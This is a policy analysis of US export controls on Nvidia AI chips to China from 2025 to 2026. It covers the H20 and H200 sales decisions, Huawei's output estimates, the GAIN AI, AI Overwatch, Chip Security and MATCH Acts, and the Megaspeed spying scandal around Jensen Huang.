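The AI Action Plan defined victory as having the largest AI ecosystem but left open whether that ecosystem should include Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wanted to sell China good chips but not the best ones. Hawks in both parties and safety advocates wanted to block those sales. Each side argued that its policy was the way to beat China.

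### The case for selling

Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they keep building on American technology. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, then has fewer customers to fund its next chip and find faults in its software. If Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, Washington could also withhold the chips in a later crisis. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reported.

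The sellers also worry that if Huawei grows strong in China, it could export cheap AI systems to other countries, as it once did with telephone networks. "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership," Nvidia said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

Some critics of the administration accept part of this reasoning. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, agreed in *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025) that the contest would come down to "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally", but he objected to what he called a haphazard and transactional export policy.

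### The case for refusing

Opponents of the sales start from each country's total compute. In a December 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS told senators that without the Biden controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). Allen cited a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business who had called the chip shortage the company's most severe problem.

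IFP argued that American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes. Safety advocates also valued the American lead because it gave time for testing.

Opponents also doubt that China would stay dependent, because Beijing has long planned for self-reliance. Freifeld and Alper quote one critic who called the hope of holding China back by selling it the H200 "a delusion".

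### How much Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. By December, White House officials expected it to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them.

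A finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a die, and Epoch AI considers that memory the main bottleneck. Moolenaar added that the 910C's key components had come from Taiwan and South Korea, including nearly three million dies that TSMC made for a Huawei shell company. Enforcement has since cut off that source. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. The stockpile may help explain that total, although the total covers many companies and includes weaker chips.

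The CFR analysts deliberately assumed a high output for Huawei of 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5, 4 and 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in those years, because Nvidia's chips are improving and its sales are growing. The White House's "few million" is close to the CFR assumption for 2026. Officials could therefore have been right about how many chips Huawei would make and still have overestimated the threat to Nvidia.

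They were also impressed by Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a server system that performed as well as a similar system of Nvidia's newest chips. Moolenaar replied that it used more than five times as many chips, a poor solution for a country short of them.

These figures favour the opponents of chip sales in the near term. The sellers' best reply is about the 2030s, because the orders Huawei receives now could determine how good its later chips are. Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, but that forecast depends on how quickly China learns to make its own memory chips. It is also unclear how much Huawei needs commercial orders when the state wants it to succeed at almost any price.

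### The H20: stopped, released and taxed

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Officials feared that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025). NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and that it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed.

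In July the administration agreed to let the sales resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. The reversal was therefore partly a trade concession, regardless of what officials thought about keeping China dependent.

Moolenaar objected in a letter of July 18, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He argued that officials should compare the H20 with the chips Chinese factories could make in quantity, rather than with better American chips as supporters of the sale had done, and that by this standard it was a large improvement. He also wrote that Tencent had almost certainly trained a model on a cluster equal to about 4,550 H20s, enough to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer.

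In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which was only partly true, because although the chip calculates slowly, its fast memory makes it good at running trained models for users.

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the revenue share an unconstitutional export tax. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The revenue share is hard to defend on security grounds, because paying the Treasury didn't reduce any danger the H20 posed, and Nvidia needed no special arrangement to sell the chip if it was harmless.

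Later that month Moolenaar offered a compromise (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025). The United States would sell China chips only slightly better than the best that China could mass-produce, and hold China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's. This would take some customers from Huawei without letting China catch up. But officials would have to know how many good chips Huawei could make, and their estimates ranged from 200,000 to a few million within six months.

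Beijing soon made the H20 dispute less urgent by telling Chinese companies to stop buying the chip, citing security concerns.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to limit the sales by giving American buyers priority. His GAIN AI Act covered advanced data-centre chips sold to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the version he introduced as a separate bill that November, sets out the procedure:

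1. The seller publishes a notice and gives Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
2. An American who asks for some or all of them gets preference, if the buyer takes real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. The seller certifies that it has no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, and that it can't foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months.
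4. It also certifies that foreign buyers aren't getting better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS would have to refuse a licence to any seller that did not provide the certification. A backlog meant firm orders that the seller couldn't fill within normal delivery times, so an ordinary waiting list would not block a sale. But during a serious shortage, the rule could work much like a ban.

The bill's sponsors included the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips and would have had priority over Chinese customers, also supported it. The bill would also have let approved American companies send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without certain licences. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, backed it too, as MacKenzie announced in *Senate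 Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*.

Nvidia said the bill was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. If so, it should have been able to certify that it had no backlog, though the public notices would still have slowed its sales. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objected more broadly that the certification would damage the global market for American chips. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, warning that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips.

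In October the Senate passed its annual defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Because senators were voting on the whole bill, the result is weak evidence of how many would have supported the chip measure alone. The House version of the bill did not include the measure.

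In November, White House officials asked members of Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Huang visited the Capitol on December 3, and negotiators left the act out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described a contest between Nvidia and an alliance of China hawks and AI safety advocates.

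### The H200 decision and the January rule

On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the U.S. government would take 25 percent. Albergotti reports that some officials saw the failure of the H20 sales as a victory for Huawei and hoped a much better chip would tempt Beijing to let American companies back in. The H200 was a compromise between the H20 and a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which cabinet members had opposed selling to China.

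Eight Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure", according to Senator Jack Reed's *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Reuters that it "puts our competitive edge up for sale". But James Mulvenon, a hawk whose research had helped persuade Trump's first administration to impose sanctions on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, expected a more limited effect.

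The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which scores about 15,800, and AMD's similar MI325X fall under both limits. Sellers must also list anyone in China, Russia and several other countries who would use the chips remotely.

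The rule applies only to chips exported from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. At the same time, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. So an H200 bound for China would enter the United States for testing and could incur the duty. This route was probably meant to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

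Banks later said the rule had adopted the core principles of his GAIN AI Act (Senator Jim Banks (2026)). The rule does require sellers to certify that American customers won't have to wait. But it has no public notice or right of first refusal, and the administration can change it without asking Congress.

### What one quota would add

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The H200 has a processing score of 15,800 and the H20 about 2,370, so 75,000 H200s have as much processing power as about 500,000 H20s.

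The gain in memory speed is much smaller. The H200's memory moves 4.8 terabytes a second and the H20's moves 4, so by this measure a quota equals only 90,000 H20s. The first measure matters more for training, and memory speed matters more for serving users. The table applies both to three imaginary labs.

| Chips the lab already has | Processing power with the quota | Memory speed with the quota |
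|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H20s | 11 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 100,000 H20s | 6 times as much | 1.9 times as much |
| 100,000 H20s and 50,000 smuggled H100s | 2.2 times as much | 1.6 times as much |

At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 75,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 39 days. A Chinese lab would still need good algorithms and data, but a single quota would supply enough compute for a training run of that size.

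The ten quotas total 750,000 chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, so the rule's 50 percent limit would allow about a million for China. According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei's 910C has a score of 12,800. On that measure, the ten quotas equal about 930,000 910C chips, nearly half the number CFR generously assumed Huawei would make in 2026.

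### China declines to buy

Few of those chips reached China. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks said China had understood the American strategy and was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In January Beijing signalled it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). An American trade official said in July that very few had reached China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China were less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

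Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips, but their government's policy kept them from buying. This is a serious problem for supporters of the sales, because American permission can't make Chinese companies dependent on American chips if Beijing won't let them buy any. Beijing could also admit just enough H200s to train China's best models and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then gain compute without becoming much more dependent.

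The refusal is also awkward for opponents of the sales, who had described China as desperate for chips. Its government turned away hundreds of thousands of them. Beijing may have been willing to accept slower progress for a few years to build up its own industry, or it may have counted on smuggled chips and data centres abroad. By the autumn of 2026, the sales had done little of the damage that hawks predicted, mainly because Beijing had refused the chips, a decision it could reverse.

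### Why most Republican hawks stayed quiet

Republicans had attacked Biden for being soft on China, but most said little publicly when Trump loosened the controls. In private they were less content. A source told Axios in January 2026 that none of the House Republicans or staff members the source had spoken to seemed to support the policy (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026).

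Trump dominates his party, so a Republican who attacks him risks losing his support at the next election and any influence over the next decision. Moolenaar's letters show how a hawk could object without attacking him. In December he warned that the H200 sales could squander the American lead, but he credited that lead to Trump and said he was "fully committed" to the president's vision. He asked for a briefing but did not demand that Trump reverse the decision.

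Other Republicans proposed bills that they presented as support for the president. Banks framed the GAIN AI Act as "America first" and said his later AI Overwatch Act would write Trump's own controls into law. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a House bill of the same name within two weeks of the H200 announcement. Mast's bill would let Congress block chip sales, but his committee promoted it as a way to help the White House enforce its own security conditions.

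Open criticism came mostly from people with less to lose. Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025) reported that Representative Don Bacon, who joined Moolenaar in criticising the 15 percent deal, was about to leave Congress. Matt Pottinger, the former Trump adviser, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that the administration was on the "wrong track", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The main exception is Moolenaar, who criticised all three decisions to allow sales while leading a House committee.

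### Trump and Xi meet in Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. The American trade representative said chip controls had not come up. Huang was among the executives expected at the state dinner when Xi came to the White House on September 24. Earlier that month, a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had drawn attention to another gap in the controls (Pao, 2026, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*).

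The day before the meeting, Schumer, Warren and Senator Andy Kim held a news conference to demand votes on bills to tighten the controls. Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", Roll Call reported. Warren said that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". The White House answered that Biden had also let critical technology go abroad. This answer was partly fair, since Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's rules, but Biden had not permitted sales of any chip as powerful as the H200.

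Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the questions they left unresolved. Democrats had feared that Trump would trade away more of the controls, but apparently he had not. The Democrats also didn't get the votes they wanted, because the defense bill containing the chip measures was stuck until after the November elections.

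## The Megaspeed affair and the chip bills in the 2027 defense bill

The defense bill that stalled before the November elections contained three measures to restrict exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. While it was stalled, Jensen Huang lost his job at Nvidia for 11 days over a scandal involving Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. The scandal made chip smuggling central to the debate.

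### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, and his House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a month later. Under that version, as Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every application to sell the most powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China and other countries of concern. Before approving a licence for a chip like the H200, the department would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

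The committee also tried to stop Nvidia from designing chips that fell just below a limit, as the company had done with the H800 and H20. The department would have to refuse any chip in the H200's class that first went on the market after January 1, 2026.

| Chip | Rule in early December 2026 | House committee's version of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Case-by-case review | Notice to Congress, if its fast memory brings it under the bill |
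| H200 | Case-by-case review | Notice to Congress and a 30-day wait |
| New chip in the H200's class | Case-by-case review | Refusal |
| Blackwell chips | Presumption of denial | Refusal |

The ban is much stronger than the review, because a president could veto a resolution against a sale. Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, so 34 senators could save the sale even if all 100 voted. Congress has had a similar power over arms exports since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions, but none has stopped an export.

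Notice can still give legislators some influence. By custom, the State Department tells the responsible committees about an arms sale weeks before giving formal notice, and generally waits if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. If the Commerce Department did the same, a few committee leaders could delay a chip sale without a vote.

The House committee wanted the Blackwell ban to last at least two years. Senators cut it to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). If the 18 months began in December 2026, the ban would end in June 2028, about seven months before President Trump leaves office.

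Banks's Senate version would restrict chip sales that Trump has allowed, although Banks says it only writes Trump's policy into law. His description is fair for the Blackwell ban. Before licensing less advanced chips, the department would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised people use the chips remotely, WBIW reported. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed further language against Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

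The House committee's version would benefit some American companies. It would exempt approved cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, from certain licences when they put chips in their own data centres in countries not on the restricted list.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act deals with what happens to chips after they leave the United States. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every advanced chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. The department could choose software, hardware or inspections of the buyer's premises.

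One software method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip had not gone to mainland China. But the method can't show who is using the chip. Chips that a Chinese company rented in a Malaysian data centre would pass the location check.

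*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticises the bill's inspections and deadlines. Rehman supports an AI pause and says she has no legal experience, but she quotes the provisions she objects to. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a buyer might know when to hide the evidence. Advance warning would help smugglers less than some other offenders, because a buyer that had already sent its chips to China would have to bring them back or fake their serial numbers. Surprise visits would still be harder to prepare for.

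Her complaint about the deadlines is stronger. A draft from May 2025 gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, half the time the later version allows. If the bill became law in December 2026, the department would have until December 2028 to assess better mechanisms and until December 2030 to require them. It could also decide not to require them. In an industry where a lead lasts months, smugglers could move several generations of chips in that time. The department could act before the deadlines, however, and Rehman wants Americans to press it to do so.

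She also objects that the department is allowed but not required to keep records of each exported chip's location and user. Hawks would want those records to catch smugglers, while Rehman wants them partly because inspectors could use them to verify an international agreement on AI.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The 2022 American controls on chipmaking tools depend on allied cooperation.

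Servicing matters because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A ban on new sales would leave China with the machines it already owns, but those would become less reliable without their makers' help. ASML could lose a lot of revenue, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its total this year.

### From committee to the Senate defense bill

The AI Overwatch Act passed Mast's committee 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Two Republicans, Rich McCormick and Andy Barr, voted against it, and a third, Darrell Issa, voted "present", according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

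The bill had angered some of Trump's supporters. A few days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it within two days. Several described it as a Democratic plan, although a Republican chairman had written it, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Mast accused Huang of using "paid minions". The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

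In February the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren joined Banks on a Senate bill she called a "re-work" of his defeated GAIN AI Act and agreed to join Cotton on chip tracking, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Mast's committee approved versions of all three bills by July.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its annual defense bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Forkast reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate version 18 to 9. In mid-July, senior senators put the three chip bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree to support.

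The chip measures stalled with the rest of the defense bill on July 14, when Senate Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Warren and other Democrats supported the chip measures themselves. The House passed its own defense bill on July 22, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

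### Objections from industry, the White House and Beijing

In September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The notice period would add delay and uncertainty to each sale, and the ban would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips came out. The immediate loss would be smaller because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

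Some AI developers, which have their own commercial interest in holding back Chinese rivals, took the other side. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a post that called the AI Overwatch Act an attack on presidential authority. But the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and presidents control exports mostly under laws Congress has passed. Khawam also cites a close precedent. In the fiscal 1999 defense bill, Congress responded to fears about technology reaching China by moving control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

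The Chinese embassy said in July that the measures would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint fits the MATCH Act better than the limits on chip sales, because Beijing was itself keeping Chinese companies from buying H200s.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

7Road International became Megaspeed in March 2023, when it expanded into cloud computing for AI, according to a Reuters timeline in BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026). In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that federal investigators were examining Megaspeed's activities and the possible export of advanced chips to China.

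On October 29, 2026, the newspaper published a more serious allegation, reporting that Jensen Huang had been the target of a Chinese spy plot. It said American intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang, a Chinese executive linked to Megaspeed and not related to him, had been passing information to Beijing. According to *AI and spies* (2026), an AFP timeline in The New Indian Express, the newspaper cited unnamed sources for the suspicion that Megaspeed had steered Nvidia chips to China.

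Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the U.S. Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

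| Allegation | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed steered Nvidia chips to China | Unnamed sources in *The New York Times* | Megaspeed said it was checking whether it had obeyed export controls and would work with the US government |
| Alice Huang passed information to Beijing | US intelligence officials, according to the newspaper | China's foreign ministry called it "baseless vilification"; Megaspeed said she had left over a year earlier |
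| Jensen Huang gave her secrets | Raised by the spying allegations | He denied it and said he did not believe she was a spy |
| The Commerce Department failed to blacklist Megaspeed | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on December 17 |

Bessent's accusation is unusual because it came from inside the cabinet. He said several other departments had supported adding Megaspeed to a trade blacklist "for months". His account suggests that the licensing system can fail even when most departments agree, because the Commerce Department manages the list. Malaysian authorities were also investigating Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, over possible chip diversion. By November 29 the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

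On November 16 the administration announced its rule on remote access. Data centres anywhere in the world would need a licence to provide large amounts of computing from advanced American chips to companies headquartered in China. The rule also imposed new licence requirements on data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore. It covers much of what McCormick wanted, but as a regulation rather than a law.

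### Trump and Huang's return

Trump first suggested that Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive, should run Nvidia. Three days later he said he was open to Huang's return, as Elon Musk and more than 158,000 others signed a letter calling for it. Huang has since told senators that Trump called him twice while Huang was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

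The board reinstated Huang on November 23, saying that senior officials had given their views and that his return posed no risk to national security. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked, "Based on what?" Representative Don Bacon said that a Chinese spy had "compromised and exploited" Huang, though nobody had publicly proved that Alice Huang was one. VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return* (2026) reported that several lawmakers thought the decision made tighter export controls more urgent.

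Republican hawks had usually avoided open conflict with Trump over chip sales. The scandal made criticism easier at first because they could direct it at Nvidia, but criticism became riskier after Trump helped Huang return. Some continued anyway. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) appeared beside a headline that Cotton would pursue the Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump.

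### The House interviews and the Senate hearing

The Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) that Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had agreed to private interviews with the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence. Huang answered questions for more than 11 hours on December 1.

Most of what the public knows about the interviews comes from summaries by Mast's Republican staff, who support the chip bills and chose what to include. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), they said Jensen Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. They also said Alice Huang had at least once had unmonitored access in China to his phone and computer, which held confidential business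 information, though this does not prove that she copied anything.

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but he later said he did not deny reports of chip smuggling. Mast accused him of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

Teter's interview the next day raised questions about the government's conduct as well as Nvidia's. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with several departments at Kessler's request.

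Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, and an export condition that every customer rejects amounts to a ban. But these conditions were supposed to protect the United States from misuse by those customers. If Teter's account is accurate, hawks have a good reason to want Congress to set some of the terms itself.

Teter also said he had asked BIS enforcement officials about their Megaspeed investigation, and they replied that discussing it would be highly unusual. In October 2025, he had ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed. After the scandal broke, Nvidia also blocked companies connected to Alice Huang, but Teter said it might not have told the manufacturers that sell servers containing its chips in Southeast Asia. A blocked customer might therefore still have been able to buy Nvidia chips through another company.

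The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on December 3. Its chairman, Tim Scott, had already ordered Nvidia to preserve records on alleged diversions and its dealings with the Justice Department, as Williams and Cirrone reported that day. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told Scott he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the law and was improving its safeguards.

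His admission settled, at least politically, whether smuggling happens, but it did not indicate the scale. On November 30, the day before his House interview, Nvidia had announced that cloud customers abroad would have to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

### What changed in Congress

Scott, whose approval was the last the package needed, first publicly supported the three bills on the day of the hearing. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had backed limits on chip sales to China in November, according to EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026).

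The scandal probably helped, but it was not the only cause, since senators had put the bills into their defense package more than three months before *The New York Times* reported the alleged spy plot. The clearest change was that other Republicans became more willing to support the bills publicly. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described growing anger at Nvidia in both parties.

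Nvidia appears to have changed its position too. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the GAIN AI Act, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act to reach agreement. An earlier version would have banned ASML and other foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised bill would allow it with American permission. The change makes the bill easier for allies to accept, but it returns part of the decision to the Commerce Department, whose judgement the hawks had come to distrust.

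Support for the three bills is unlikely to depend on which party runs the Banking Committee. Warren, its senior Democrat, backs all of them and wants chips tagged so that officials can tell which country each chip is in. One of her aides described tighter chip controls as part of her technology agenda.

As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill and neither chamber had voted on it, so the three chip bills were not yet law and their details could still change. Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions on December 17, and the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

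## How lawmakers and advocates line up across the issues

The three chip bills put Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most liberal Democrats, on the same side as Tom Cotton, one of its most conservative Republicans. But their agreement on chips is a weak predictor of how either would vote on rules for American AI companies.

The table compares ten lawmakers on four questions. A cell is blank where no vote, bill or dated statement makes the lawmaker's position clear, so a blank does not mean opposition.

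| Lawmaker | Chips for China | Lab security | Federal override of state AI laws | Pause or binding safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cotton, Republican senator | Wrote the Chip Security Act, 2025 | | Voted to remove the ban on state laws, 2025 | |
| Jim Banks, Republican senator | Wrote the Senate AI Overwatch Act, 2026 | Bill to let labs share warnings, July 2026 | Voted to remove the ban, 2025 | Letter calling for oversight, May 2026 |
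| John Moolenaar, Republican representative | Opposed H200 sales, December 2025 | Bill for an NSA security guide, June 2025 | Voted for the tax bill containing the ban, May 2025 | |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Bill to ban AI trade with China, January 2025 | | Voted to remove the ban; opposed a second attempt, 2025 | Bill for mandatory testing, September 2025 |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | | | Proposed the ban, then voted to remove it, 2025 | Called heavy regulation a "terrible idea", 2024 |
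| Todd Young, Republican senator | | Senate bill for an NSA security guide | Voted to remove the ban, 2025 | Roadmap that left rules to committees, 2024 |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator | Co-sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, 2026 | | Voted to remove the ban, 2025 | |
| Mark Warner, Democratic senator | Called chip policy haphazard, December 2025 | Bill covering theft of models, July 2026 | Voted to remove the ban, 2025 | |
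| Chuck Schumer, Democratic senator | Urged passage of all three chip bills, November 2026 | Demanded a briefing on spying at AI firms, November 2026 | Voted to remove the ban, 2025 | Roadmap that left rules to committees, 2024 |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democratic representative | Called for tighter controls, November 2026 | Bill for an NSA security guide, June 2025 | Voted against the tax bill, May 2025 | Said he was working on an AGI safety bill, June 2025 |

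### Where the parties mix

Bills on chips and lab security draw sponsors almost evenly from both parties. The AI Overwatch Act had three Senate sponsors from each party, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Young wrote his lab-security bill with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Warner's text, published by his office (2026), lists model theft among the weaknesses of AI systems, along with attacks that degrade their safety training.

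Opponents of chip sales to China disagree about exports in general. Sen. Cotton and Rep. Bill Huizenga told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the world's computing infrastructure "must be built on American technology" and that the United States should export chips "at scale" while stopping smugglers, according to Cotton's office. Nvidia could accept most of that. Warren objects more to Nvidia itself and said in September 2026 that "tech billionaires" should not decide AI policy, Roll Call reported.

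The column on state laws makes senators look more united than they are. All eight in the table joined the 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, including Cruz, who had proposed it to help America compete with China. The two House votes were on a huge tax bill, so they are weak evidence of members' views on AI.

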